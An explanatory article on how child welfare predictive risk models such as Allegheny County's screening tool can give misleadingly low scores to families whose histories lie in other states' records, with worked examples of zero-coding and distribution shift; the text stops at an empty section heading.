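# Why predictive risk models can miss families whose histories are absent from their data

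## How a child welfare risk score is built and used

Child protection agencies in the United States run hotlines that take reports of suspected abuse and neglect. For each report, or referral, agency staff decide whether to send an investigator to the home ("screen in") or close the matter without a visit ("screen out"). Some agencies give these staff a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses past records to estimate how likely a specified outcome is in a new case. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has had one since August 2016. Its model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), converts data about a family from the county's databases into a score from 1 to 20.

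Suppose a mother and her two children, aged 8 and 11, move to Pittsburgh from another state. The child welfare agency there had received five reports about them in two years, and the older child had spent four months in foster care. A month after the move, a teacher calls the hotline because both children keep coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. This family poses a problem for the county's risk-scoring tool because Allegheny County's databases hold almost nothing about people who moved there only a month ago. What score they get and how much it matters depend on how the developers built the tool and on the county's rules for using it.

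### Features, labels and training data

Developers build a predictive risk model from old cases whose outcomes they already know. They describe each case by features, such as how many referrals named the child in the past year or how many months a parent has spent in the county jail. They also give each case a label recording whether the outcome they want to predict took place. They then use a fitting procedure to look for the combination of features that best reproduces the labels in these training data. They keep some of the old cases out of the fitting so that they can test the model on them.

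The fullest public description of the AFST covers Version 2, which replaced the original in November 2018. Its developers, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), report in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that they started with 82,211 records, each pairing one child with one referral made between April 2010 and July 2014. The label was whether a court ordered the child's removal from home within two years. Each record had 451 candidate features. Some came from the referral, such as the allegations and the ages of the people named. Others came from birth records and the county's child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioral health records.

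The developers then discarded almost half of the records, keeping only the 45,801 in which the county had investigated. They did this because of a problem statisticians call selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. If a screener closed a referral in 2012, nobody knows whether an investigation would have ended in a removal. Oregon DHS, the state's human services department, dealt with this in its 2019 tool by building one model for investigated reports and another for the rest, with a later investigation as the second model's label. Version 1 of the AFST also had a second model, which predicted whether a new referral would follow a closed one. The county dropped it, partly because high scores could reflect custody disputes in which people call repeatedly about the same matter.

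For Version 2 the developers chose LASSO regression, a method that gives each feature a weight and discards features that add little. It kept 126 of the 451. A child's predicted risk rises with the sum

*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₁₂₆*x*₁₂₆

in which each *x* is the value of a feature, each *b* is its weight, and *b*₀ is a constant that is the same for every child. A feature with the value 0 adds nothing to the sum, and Version 2 also enters 0 where the data behind a feature are missing. Two more elaborate methods, random forests and XGBoost, ranked the test cases about equally well, and the developers preferred a list of weights because it is easier to put into service and to debug.

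Given two randomly chosen children from the test cases, one whom a court later removed from home and one who stayed, the model ranks the removed child as higher risk about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The developers had reported slightly higher figures for Version 1 but later found them overstated, because siblings could be split between the training and test cases.

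The screener sees a score from 1 to 20, not the predicted probability. To create the scores, the developers sorted the children's predictions from lowest to highest and divided them into 20 bands, each holding about 5 percent of the cases. A score of 20 means that a child's predicted risk is in the top 5 percent, and a score of 10 does not mean a 50 percent risk. In the test data, courts removed a child within two years in around 55 percent of the referrals that scored 20.

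Figures like that last one are used to judge calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. If a model assigns a 10 percent risk to a thousand children and about a hundred of them are later removed, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration describes groups and does not guarantee an accurate score for a particular family. For the family from out of state, the error that matters is a false negative, a case with a low score in which the outcome occurs. The outcome here is removal, so if a child with a low score suffers serious harm that no agency ever discovers, the case is counted in the test data as a correct prediction.

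### One referral, from the call to the decision

In Pennsylvania the teacher's call goes first to ChildLine, a state-run hotline. State staff sort each referral into one of two legal categories before passing it to the county (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services*, 2022). Allegations that meet the legal definition of abuse fall under Child Protective Services, and the county must investigate all of them, whatever the risk score. Allegations of neglect mostly fall under General Protective Services, where the county may choose whether to investigate. Hunger and dirty clothes belong in this second category, as did about 82 percent of referrals in the period after the tool's introduction, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase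 2]* (2024).

A county call screener now checks the details with the caller, adds any other relevant household members, and looks up the names in the Data Warehouse, the county's store of linked records from its own services (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The screener then runs the AFST, which automatically retrieves the features and calculates a score for every child in the home, but displays only the highest. If the 8-year-old scores 6 and the 11-year-old scores 9, the screener sees 9.

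A referral receives the highest score of any child on it, so referrals tend to score higher than individual records. The scale is built so that 15 percent of individual records score 18 to 20, but about 24 percent of referrals qualified for the county's high-risk rule in 2019 because one high-scoring child is enough.

The screener weighs the score together with the allegations and the rest of the file, then makes a recommendation, which a supervisor reviews. The office makes more than 80 such decisions a day. If the supervisor agrees to screen the referral in, an investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and has to finish within 60 days. Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so it influences only the screening decision. But if a misleadingly low score helps lead the office to close a referral, the case never reaches an investigator, who might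 well have learned about the foster care placement from the mother or the school.

The county has protocols for very high and very low scores that replace the number on the screen with a message and set a default decision. These protocols have changed over the years.

| | Version 2, as of April 2019 | Rules as of April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol (default: investigate) | Highest score above 17, and a child aged 16 or younger | Highest score 18 to 20, and a child younger than 16 |
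| Low-risk protocol (default: close) | Highest score below 11, and all children aged 12 or older | Highest score 12 or below, and all children aged 7 or older |

Under the 2019 rules, a supervisor could override the high-risk default but had to give written reasons. The low-risk protocol was weaker and applied to only about 4 percent of referrals. Rittenhouse and her co-authors note that a screener could investigate such a referral without a supervisor's approval. The protocol also made few mistakes in the test data by its own standard. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that about 7.6 percent of the referrals it flagged ended in a child's removal. These were the false negatives that the developers could count, and they made up 1.5 percent of all referrals that ended in removal.

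Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the county widened the low-risk rule in October 2019. For the family from out of state, with children of 8 and 11, a top score of 9 would have appeared in April 2019 as a 9 on a colored bar, with no recommendation. Under the later rule, the same score brings up the low-risk message and a default of closing the referral. The wider rule makes a falsely low score more likely to trigger that default, though the supervisor can still decide otherwise, and the county says that supervisors regularly override both defaults.

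The rules that apply in 2026 are harder to establish. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the tool as still in use but gives no version number or thresholds. The 2024 review mentions Version 3 scores from July 2019 onward, so the county probably no longer uses the Version 2 described above. The April 2024 thresholds appear to be the latest the county has made public. The current page also describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the 2024 review and the Version 2 documentation both give the predicted outcome as removal from home, which depends on someone finding the harm and a judge acting.

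### Where agencies use such models

Only a handful of agencies have followed Allegheny so far. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* reports that representatives of 21 state and local agencies attended a federal roundtable on the models in December 2025, and that only four of the states present had counties that used them. Idaho was then planning a pilot for January and a statewide launch for March. By June 2026, FREOPP, a think tank that advocates for these tools, listed Idaho's model as deployed statewide, at the central intake office and in the supervision of investigations. Los Angeles County began a pilot in 2021 and now uses its model countywide to help supervisors oversee investigations that are already open, so a low score there does not decide whether anyone visits the family. Three Colorado counties (Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer) and Northampton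 County, Pennsylvania, use models at the hotline, among other places.

Few of these systems have Allegheny's range of data. Most models rely on what an agency's own case management system contains, and some states deliberately restrict them to child welfare records, as FREOPP's *Predictive Risk Model FAQ* explains. A statewide database such as Idaho's should keep track of a family that moves between Idaho counties, but it won't include the earlier Utah records of a family that arrives from there.

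The federal government wants more agencies to adopt the models. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which is responsible for federal child welfare funding, argued in its March 2026 issue brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* that the checklists most agencies fill in by hand are slow, prone to error and barely predictive, and that automated models do better on all three. In August it awarded grants to test the models. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* lists the recipients as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets roughly $600,000 for a three-year pilot starting on September 30, 2026. Some will use their models to sort hotline calls, others to help with foster care placements or cut paperwork.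 States outside the program can claim a federal match of 50 percent for certain costs.

Other agencies have tried such tools and dropped them. In 2017, Illinois stopped using Rapid Safety Feedback, an Eckerd Connects product that picked out open cases for review, after it had predicted little. *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2021 survey by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union, found that Alaska, Louisiana, Ohio and Oklahoma had later dropped it too. Ohio and Oklahoma are therefore making their second attempt at using such tools. Oregon stopped using its hotline tool in 2022, according to an Associated Press report that year, but StateScoop still listed the state as a user in December 2025.

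### The dispute over the tools

Before the AFST, Allegheny's staff could look up much of the data the tool uses, but they had little time to read it and no guidance on how to weigh it. They closed about one in four of the referrals that the model rates as highest-risk and investigated almost half of those it rates as lowest-risk. After the tool was introduced, investigations shifted toward high-scoring children and away from low-scoring ones. A Stanford evaluation commissioned by the county also found that repeat referrals within six months fell among neglect-type cases but rose among abuse cases, which the tool does not affect. The comparison is reasonable, but the county changed other policies at the same time and the later period overlapped with the pandemic. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no significant change in the gap between Black and White families' investigation rates across all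 referrals, but the gap nearly disappeared at scores of 19 and 20. Two of the three researchers disclosed that they had built the tool.

Critics object most to the data the models use as evidence of maltreatment. Samant and colleagues point out that removal from home is only a proxy for maltreatment, and that it depends on caseworkers, hospital staff and others whose past decisions produced the racial and economic disparities the tools are meant to remedy. A community that agencies have watched closely has longer records, which can produce higher scores. Higher scores bring more investigations, which lengthen the records again. Parents do not learn that a score played any part. According to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), the federal Justice Department was reportedly scrutinizing Allegheny's tool in 2023; the county replied that the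 evidence pointed to smaller racial disparities and that its staff make the final decisions. These criticisms concern families on whom the county holds a great deal of data, but the mother who arrived last month has a lower score because the records that would have raised it are in another state's files.

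## How a missing history turns into a low score

None of the data sources for Version 2 of the AFST belongs to another state, so the tool cannot use the five reports or the foster care placement. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) studied this gap after a 2006 law required it to set up a national child abuse registry. In a 2009 interim report, HHS counted 40 to 45 states that had their own registries but found no system for checking them all, and it described inquiries between states as often slow and cumbersome. HHS found in a later feasibility study that all states have procedures for answering questions about a named person, but they answer one request at a time. A search of Allegheny County's Data Warehouse does not trigger such a request.

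The county may have too little data on a family for the tool to produce a score. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the tool produces a score only if the Data Warehouse holds more than demographic details such as age and address for at least one person on the referral. Suppose the mother and children are staying with her sister, who has lived in Pittsburgh for years and once had county-funded counseling. The sister's counseling record lets the tool score both children, even though the county knows almost nothing about them. But the record doesn't affect their scores, because Version 2's behavioral health features cover only parents, alleged perpetrators and the child being scored.

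### Filling in the features

Version 2 enters 0 where data are missing, a practice called zero-coding. In a footnote to their list of features, Vaithianathan and colleagues add that many, but not all, categories of features also have a missing-data indicator, an extra feature set to 1 when a value is missing. The fitting procedure can then give missing cases their own weight, so the model need not treat them as true zeros.

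Suppose that three of the five reports about the newly arrived family came in the past year, and that the older child left foster care eight months ago. Suppose also that the mother spent two months of the past year in jail in her old state and had publicly funded treatment for depression there. The table shows the values the older child would have if all this had happened in Allegheny County, the values the tool probably enters, and the values for a child whose family has always lived in Pittsburgh and has no history to record.

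| Feature in Version 2 | Same history, but local | Newly arrived family | Lifelong residents, no history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals naming the child, past 365 days | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Child's foster care placements, past 365 days | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent's months in Allegheny County Jail, past year | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent has no behavioral health history (1 = none) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| County had an ID for the child before this referral | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
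| Father's education missing from birth record | 0 | 1 | Usually 0 |

The newcomers and the lifelong residents have identical values in the first four rows, which are meant to capture the family's history. Because so many of these values are zero, the weighted sum behind the score consists mostly of the constant, *b*₀, and information from the current call, such as the children's ages, the people in the household and the allegation.

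The clearest case is Version 2's 13 jail features, which by definition count only time in Allegheny County Jail. A parent who spent two months in a neighboring county's jail would get a 0, just like a parent who was never jailed. The child welfare features are limited by time as well as place. The foster care features cover at most the previous 548 days, so a placement that ended three years ago would not register even if it had happened in Pittsburgh.

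A missing-data indicator can help only when a value is recognizably missing. When the tool searches for earlier referrals of the 11-year-old and finds none, it gets a valid count of 0, so there is no blank field to flag. The final list has indicators for a missing age, missing details on the birth record and a missing poverty rate, but none for earlier referrals, foster care, jail or juvenile probation. It is unclear from the documentation whether the developers never built such indicators or LASSO discarded them, as it might if they applied to few children.

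The feature in the fifth row of the table comes closest to marking a newcomer. It is 1 if the child's number in the county's client index is older than the referral, and 0 otherwise. Similar features cover other children and other adults on the referral, though the final list has none for parents. A child who arrived last month will often have a 0, but so will a child born in Pittsburgh whose family has never used a county service. A newcomer who signed up for a service last week will have a 1. The feature records whether the county had dealt with the child before, which is a poor guide to record coverage, meaning how much of the child's past the county's databases could have captured.

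Allegheny County also uses a model to rank homeless people for housing, and that tool treats the age of a client's ID and the client's time in the county as separate questions. As Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) describe in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, the model checks whether the ID has existed for at least 90 days. Staff must also use a separate questionnaire for anyone who moved to the county within the last 90 days or has not lived there consistently, however old the ID is.

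Zero-coding does less harm where another feature shows what the zeros mean. The Los Angeles model has a set of features about a child's siblings that are all 0 when the referral names no sibling. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues explain in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* that the model also has a count of siblings. A count of 0 distinguishes a child with no siblings on the referral from a child whose siblings have no history. The model takes all 292 of its features from California's statewide child welfare system, so, as in Idaho, a family's record remains available after a move within the state.

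### Residents with empty records

A family that never left Pennsylvania can also end up with zeros, because state law requires old reports to be deleted and the tool cannot use them after that. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives the limits as one year and 120 days for an unfounded report, and five years and 120 days for a founded one, counted from the report or from the end of services, or until the child turns 23. The shorter limit is about 485 days, but some features are supposed to cover 548 days, so an unfounded report from 500 days ago counts as zero even though it falls inside that window.

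These deletions are deliberate. The county says that earlier reports help to predict removal whether or not investigators confirmed them, so deleting them presumably makes the model somewhat less accurate, but it also keeps an unsubstantiated accusation from counting against a family permanently. The law does not give families the same protection from all the data in the model. An unfounded report about a resident can be deleted after 16 months, but a single night in jail stays in the model indefinitely. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit based on data and model weights that the county supplied, objects to features that record whether a person has ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, because nothing a family does can change them.

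The tool can also miss records when one person has more than one ID number. The county's software looks for these duplicates by estimating how likely two entries are to be the same person, but it misses some. If a woman's earlier referrals are under her maiden name and the screener's search finds only a newer ID in her married name, the tool can calculate a score without those referrals. Programming errors can have the same effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues' *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines one that fed false zeros into the tool in 2016 and 2017.

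Families who have never moved can also have missing histories, because the county's behavioral health data come from publicly funded treatment. The ACLU points out that families who use private services for the same conditions probably do not appear in the data. The auditors compared people whose features were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioral health record, and those with the record scored 0 to 3 points higher. A parent with private insurance can therefore get a lower score than a parent on Medicaid with the same illness.

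With the housing tool, white clients were about twice as likely as Black clients to go through the separate questionnaire, which Cheng and colleagues attribute largely to the county's poorer data on white clients. Homeless adults are a different population from families reported to a hotline, but the finding is a reminder that even long-term residents can have incomplete records.

### What a model learns from an empty record

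All these families have the same zeros in the training data as the much larger number for whom nothing happened. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a similar mixture at a regional healthcare provider, whose electronic records marked only 40.5 percent of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. Public health data put the true rate among adults in the region between 75.7 and 90.3 percent. Many people had received their shots at pharmacies or stadiums, and the hospital had not been told. If the tested patients were vaccinated at the regional rate, between 59 and 84 percent of those with no vaccination on record had been vaccinated.

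Zhou and colleagues write the recorded value of a feature as the true value multiplied by 1 if the information reached the database and by 0 if it did not. Two months in jail in another state that never reached the database are therefore recorded as 2 × 0 = 0, the same value as no time in jail, correctly recorded (0 × 1 = 0). A model that receives only the recorded value cannot distinguish the two cases.

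It must also give both cases the same prediction. A model is a fixed calculation, so two children with identical features get identical scores whatever the method. The best it can do for an empty record is to predict the average outcome among all the families who have one. Let *q* be the share of newly arrived families among them, *r* the risk of removal for the residents and *s* the risk for the newcomers. Then

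learned risk = (1 − *q*) × *r* + *q* × *s*

The following numbers are invented to show the size of the effect. Out of 2,000 referrals with an empty record, 1,900 concern residents with a 5 percent risk and 100 concern newcomers with a 20 percent risk. Courts remove children in 95 of the first group and 20 of the second, 115 in all. The learned risk is 115 out of 2,000, or 5.75 percent:

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%

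The prediction is perfectly calibrated for the 2,000 referrals as a group, since 5.75 percent of them end in removal. But it is slightly too high for the residents and too low by a factor of about 3.5 for the newcomers.

The Version 2 training data contained about 4.4 children who stayed at home for each child a court removed, which implies an average risk of roughly 18 percent among investigated children. The hypothetical newcomers, at 20 percent, would be slightly above that average, but the model would place them far below it.

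The shortfall for each newcomer is (1 − *q*) × (*s* − *r*), which is 14.25 percentage points in the example. It grows as newcomers become rarer. If half of the empty records belonged to newcomers, the model would learn a risk of 12.5 percent and understate newcomers' risk by a factor of only 1.6. With very few newcomers, the prediction is almost the same as the residents' own rate. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, because two million referrals with the same mixture would also average 5.75 percent. Random forests and XGBoost, the more elaborate methods that Allegheny's developers tried, would not help either, because they would start from the same inputs. The formula assumes a model flexible enough to fit every combination of features separately. Version 2 is less flexible and assigns each feature one weight across all families, so its prediction for an empty record could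 be somewhat above or below the true average.

If the data reliably marked newly arrived families, the model in the example could learn a risk of 5 percent for residents and 20 percent for newcomers. An unreliable mark helps less. Suppose the only clue is whether the county had an ID for the child before the referral, and that 90 of the 100 newcomers and 400 of the 1,900 residents had none. Those 490 referrals would lead to 38 removals (18 of newcomers' children and 20 of residents'), so the model would learn a risk of about 7.8 percent. It would still understate the risk for the 90 newcomers without an ID by a factor of about 2.6, and it would predict about 5.1 percent for the other ten.

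Recording exactly which data are missing may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a model has a missing-data indicator for every feature, the relationship between its inputs and the outcome stays the same when the rate of missing data changes, which is one of several ways new cases can differ from training data. Their proof assumes that the chance of a value being missing doesn't depend on the value itself or on anything else that is incompletely recorded. Data on families that move may violate that assumption. HHS mentions cases in which children died or suffered serious injuries after their families fled to another state during or after an investigation. If a family moves because of its record, the missing record is a sign of risk, but the same data are missing for a family that moves for a reason unrelated to risk, such as a new job.

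### Scores that come out too high

The formula does not require *s* to be larger than *r*. Many newcomers have never had any contact with a child welfare agency. If the 100 newcomers in the example had a risk of 3 percent, the learned risk would be 4.9 percent, and the model would overstate their risk instead. Neither the Version 2 documentation nor the county's FAQ gives figures showing whether newcomers as a group are riskier than residents with equally empty records.

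A newcomer's record is also rarely all zeros, and some of its entries may raise the score. Version 2 uses birth records, and a child born in another state presumably has none in the county's data. The indicators for missing birth details are then set to 1, and their weights reflect local children who had gaps in their birth records. If those gaps were common where no father was named, for instance, the fitting procedure may have linked them to higher risk. The same weights would then raise the score of a child from Ohio with two well-documented parents.

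Zeros on the birth record can also raise a score by hiding facts that would have lowered it. The features include whether the mother was married, whether she had a college degree and whether private insurance paid for the delivery. Each of these probably lowers the predicted risk, and a newcomer whose mother fits one of them loses that reduction. Version 1's data on public benefits could have a similar effect. According to the county, 45 percent of families receiving benefits had lower scores than similar families without them, so a missing benefits record could have raised such a family's score. The developers left benefits data out of Version 2 because the format had changed. They have not published the Version 2 weights, which the county provides on request, so the documentation alone does not show whether missing records do more to raise scores or to lower them.

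The model can use the current allegation even when a family has no recorded history. Version 1 left allegations out, but call screeners asked for them, so Version 2 has features for 14 categories of current allegation, including neglect, physical maltreatment and a caregiver's substance abuse. A serious allegation can raise a score that the empty record would otherwise keep low. In the case of the hungry children, much depends on how the screener classifies the call. "Neglect" is one of the current-allegation features, but "Inadequate physical care", which might fit hunger and dirty clothes just as well, appears in the final list only as a count of earlier referrals, which is zero for this family.

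The mother and her children probably get a lower score than they would if the county had their history, because these models rely most on information like the five reports and the recent placement. The score may still not be low in absolute terms.

### How many families have records in more than one state

The federal government tried to count part of this group for the proposed registry. In *Interstate Perpetrators of Child Maltreatment*, Brown, Hale and Yuan (2012) estimated that 7,852 of the 512,790 people whom state agencies found responsible for abuse or neglect in 2009 (1.5 percent) had a similar finding against them in another state within roughly the previous five years. The estimate for Pennsylvania was 55 people.

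To reach this estimate, the researchers collected records from 22 states with 54 percent of the US population. They compared each state's 2009 perpetrators with those of the other 21 states from 2005 to 2009. Matching on a coded last name and first initial linked 88.6 percent of perpetrators to someone in another state, far too many to be useful. Adding sex and date of birth cut this to 2,022 people, or 0.8 percent. They then used census migration data to estimate how many more would have matched if all states had taken part. As a rough check, they multiplied the share of perpetrators thought to reoffend within five years (16.7 percent) by the share of people who move between states in that time (8.9 percent), which also gives about 1.5 percent.

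Brown and colleagues regard their figure as an upper-end estimate because some of the matches probably paired different people. When they also required that a child in both reports have the same date of birth, only 27 percent of the matches remained. That test is too strict, since the two reports could involve different children, but it suggests that a good number of the matches were false. Identification was also a problem for the registry itself, because the 2006 law restricted its identifying information to the perpetrator's name. HHS told Congress that the limits on the registry's contents would prevent accurate identification.

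But 1.5 percent is also too low as a measure of hidden histories, because it leaves out most of the relevant people. It includes only people for whom agencies in two states both confirmed maltreatment. That excludes a parent with five unconfirmed reports in another state, as well as a parent with a confirmed finding in another state whose new case goes unconfirmed. Brown and colleagues expected checks early in an investigation to find several times as many matches. Pennsylvania's numbers may be especially incomplete. The state reported only 3,111 confirmed perpetrators in 2009, compared with 57,389 in New York, probably in part because Pennsylvania's legal definition of abuse excludes most of the neglect referrals that the AFST helps to screen.

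The study also offers some evidence on whether people with a record in another state are a higher risk. Thirty percent of the interstate perpetrators had a child removed from home in 2009, compared with about 20 percent of the others. The types of maltreatment were similar in both groups, and only four of the interstate perpetrators were linked to a child's death. The gap in removals is smaller than the fourfold difference in the invented example, but it can't be used to set *s* or *r* because the groups are different. The study compares people with at least two confirmed findings with all other confirmed perpetrators, many of whom had long local records, while the formula compares newcomers of every kind with residents who have no record.

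The count also cannot include the families whom a low score harmed most, because it covers only people with a confirmed finding in the new state, which requires an investigation. If the Allegheny office closes the teacher's referral without investigating, the state will not count the mother as an interstate perpetrator, whatever happened before she moved.

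## In what sense the family lies outside the training data

Machine-learning researchers call a case unlike those a model learned from an out-of-distribution case. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies the term whenever the joint distribution of features and outcomes differs between training and use. Write *X* for the features the tool receives and *Y* for the outcome, which is 1 if a court removes the child within two years. The joint distribution then has two parts:

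P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*)

P(*X*) describes how common each combination of features is, and P(*Y* | *X*) is the removal rate among children who share a combination. Either can change while the other stays the same, and the consequences for a family depend on which one changes.

The mother and two children who arrived last month differ from the training data in P(*Y* | *X*). Their nearly empty record is common, so a check for unusual inputs would not flag it, but their risk is probably higher than that of most families with the same record.

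Suppose instead that a woman from Ohio and her three children move in with a man who has always lived in Pittsburgh. Three earlier referrals to the county named him, and he once spent time in its jail. A neighbor reports him for hitting the oldest child. The tool receives a long record for the alleged perpetrator and almost nothing for anyone else, a combination that may be very rare in the training data. Here P(*X*) is low, so the model has to extrapolate from families that only partly resemble this one. The children may also have histories in Ohio, in which case the household has both problems.

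How unusual the household looks depends partly on the role the screener gives the man. The feature list published by Vaithianathan and colleagues has separate entries for parents, alleged perpetrators, other children and other adults. An old jail stay counts if he is listed as an alleged perpetrator, but if the screener lists him only as another adult, the only jail feature is whether he is in jail on the day of the referral.

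A model can still do well on a combination of features that is absent from its training data if each feature affects risk in roughly the same way whatever the others are. Many children must have such a combination, because twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, and Version 2 has 126 features, fitted to 32,224 records. The household from Ohio is a harder case because a "no record" entry for a child in that household means something different from what it usually means in the training data.

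### Covariate, conditional and missingness shift

In the definitions below, P is the training data and Q is the cases the tool scores now. *T* is a person's true history, and *R* is 1 for each item that reached the database and 0 for each item that did not, so the recorded history is *X* = *T* × *R*. The examples are invented.

| Kind of shift | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Q(*X*) ≠ P(*X*), but Q(*Y* \| *X*) = P(*Y* \| *X*) | A grandmother of 67 with a complete local record is raising four grandchildren. Such households have become more common, but their removal rate is the same as before. |
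| Conditional shift | Q(*Y* \| *X*) ≠ P(*Y* \| *X*) | The newly arrived mother and her two children have an ordinary empty record and a higher risk than most families with one. |
| Missingness shift | Q(*T*, *Y*) = P(*T*, *Y*), but Q(*R* \| *T*, *Y*) ≠ P(*R* \| *T*, *Y*) | A Pittsburgh father's clinic stops sending its treatment records to the county, so he now looks like a man who never had treatment. |

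Conditional shift is also called concept shift or *Y*|*X*-shift. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable. Treating newcomers as a covariate shift would make this mistake, because it assumes that an empty record means the same for them as for everyone else.

Missingness shift describes how data were lost, and conditional shift can be the result. Suppose that 40 percent of the Pittsburgh families reported to the hotline have an earlier referral, all of them on file. Courts remove a child from 30 percent of these families and from 5 percent of the rest. Newcomers are the same in both respects, except that none of their earlier referrals is on file. Among residents with no referral on file, the removal rate is 5 percent. Among newcomers, who all have no referral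 on file, it is

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

A model trained on the residents would therefore understate the newcomers' risk by a factor of three, even though both groups have the same overall rate of 15 percent. An agency could truthfully report that families from other states have an average risk and still score them much too low. The relevant comparison is with residents who have an empty record.

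### When missing records break a model, and when a correction exists

In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou and colleagues focus on data that does not mark which values are missing. They assume that true histories and outcomes follow the same distribution in the old and new data, and that each feature goes missing at a fixed rate within each dataset, independently of everything else. P(*Y* | *X*) then changes whenever the rates differ between the datasets, so a model optimal for the old data is generally not optimal for the new.

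Their simplest example has two features that carry the same information. A parent's drug problem, for instance, might appear in both jail and treatment records, but the jail records might be mostly missing from the training data. A linear model trained on that data will put nearly all its weight on the treatment records. If the county then applies it to people whose treatment records are mostly missing, the model gives almost no weight to the jail records that could have replaced them. As the missing rates approach these extremes, the model's error approaches that of predicting the average for everyone.

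The error can also be much worse than that. In the second example, two features push the outcome in opposite directions and tend to occur together. Let *X*₁ measure a family's history and *X*₂ the help it has received, on scales where both average zero, and suppose that

*X*₂ = 3*X*₁ + noise

*Y* = 3*X*₁ − *X*₂ + noise

where *X*₁ and both noise terms have a variance of 1. Families with worse histories get more help, and the two effects cancel on average, which leaves *Y* with a variance of 2. A model trained on complete data learns the correct weights, 3 and −1. If *X*₁ then goes missing, the model still subtracts for the help but no longer adds for the history. Its average squared error is 3² + 1 = 10, five times the error from always guessing the average. Zhou and colleagues prove that suitable weights can make this ratio as large as one likes. A family could end up in this position if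 it moved to Pittsburgh, began receiving county services and then became the subject of a referral, because the services would be on file and the reasons for them would not.

A correction exists under the same assumptions, even though nobody can work out how much data are missing. If 25 percent of people have an earlier referral on file, the true figure could be 25 percent with no records lost or 50 percent with half of them lost. But recorded nonzero values are always genuine, so the ratio of their rates in two datasets shows how complete one is relative to the other. Suppose that 40 percent of the training cases and 10 percent of the new cases have a referral on file. The new data are then a quarter as complete as the training data, so the correction is to erase three quarters of the recorded referrals from the training data at random and refit the model.

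Every 100 training families would then include 90 with no referral on file: 60 who never had one and 30 whose referral the procedure erased. At the removal rates used above, courts would remove children from 3 of the 60 and 9 of the 30, so the refitted model would predict 12 out of 90, or about 13 percent, for an empty record instead of 5 percent. For newcomers with no history on file, the procedure erases every referral and the prediction becomes the correct 15 percent. Erasing data helps only if the new cases are less complete than the old ones. For linear models, Zhou and colleagues derive a formula that also works when the new cases are more complete, provided that no feature is missing from all the training cases.

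An agency would have trouble using this correction, because it needs newcomers as a separate group and Allegheny's features do not reliably mark them. It also treats every shortfall in recorded history as lost data. If only 10 percent of the new families had ever been the subject of a referral, and the files were complete, the right prediction for an empty record would still be 5 percent, but the correction would raise it to 13 percent. If the new cases mix newcomers with residents, records do not go missing one feature at a time, because a move to another state removes nearly all of a family's history at once.

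The results of Zhou and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on the assumptions. They simulated the two-feature examples with one feature missing in 90 percent of training cases and 10 percent of new cases, and the other missing in 10 percent of training cases and 90 percent of new cases. Where the features carried the same information, an uncorrected linear model had an error of 1.26 times the variance of the outcome, which is worse than guessing the average. Applying the formula cut the error to 0.19, compared with 0.18 for a model trained directly on the new data. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had an error of 0.17 without any correction because it could use whichever feature was present. Where the features had opposing effects, the error was 0.48 for uncorrected XGBoost and 0.21 for the corrected linear model.

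The corrections did not help on real records. The researchers trained linear models to predict death within 48 hours at one hospital and tested them at another, using about 3,000 intensive care patients from each. In one direction, given a patient who died and one who survived, the uncorrected model ranked the pair correctly 59 percent of the time, and the two corrected versions did so 54 and 56 percent of the time. A model trained at the test hospital reached 71 percent. In the other direction, too, both corrections did slightly worse than no correction. The hospitals probably differed in more than their record-keeping, and values do not go missing at random, because doctors order tests according to a patient's condition. Both problems also apply to families who move.

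Even if the tool could detect that a history was missing, its developers would have to decide what to predict. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, distinguish two options using the example of a trauma patient whose use of blood thinners is unknown. Doctors can ignore the gap and use the general rate of brain injury, or they can treat the gap as evidence of injury, since a patient with a brain injury is less able to list medications. For the newcomers, the model would predict the average removal rate across the histories they might have under the first option, and the rate among families whose history is missing under the second. A model that treats the gap as a true zero instead predicts the rate for people known to have no history.

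Catoire and colleagues show that a model can learn to use the absence of data as evidence, whatever the reason for it. However, *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) cautions that models with missing-data indicators can also perform worse if the pattern of missing values changes after training. *MIRRAMS* (2025) simulates extra missing values during training to prepare a model for unfamiliar patterns, but a poorly chosen simulation rate can itself harm performance.

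### How different models treat an unfamiliar combination

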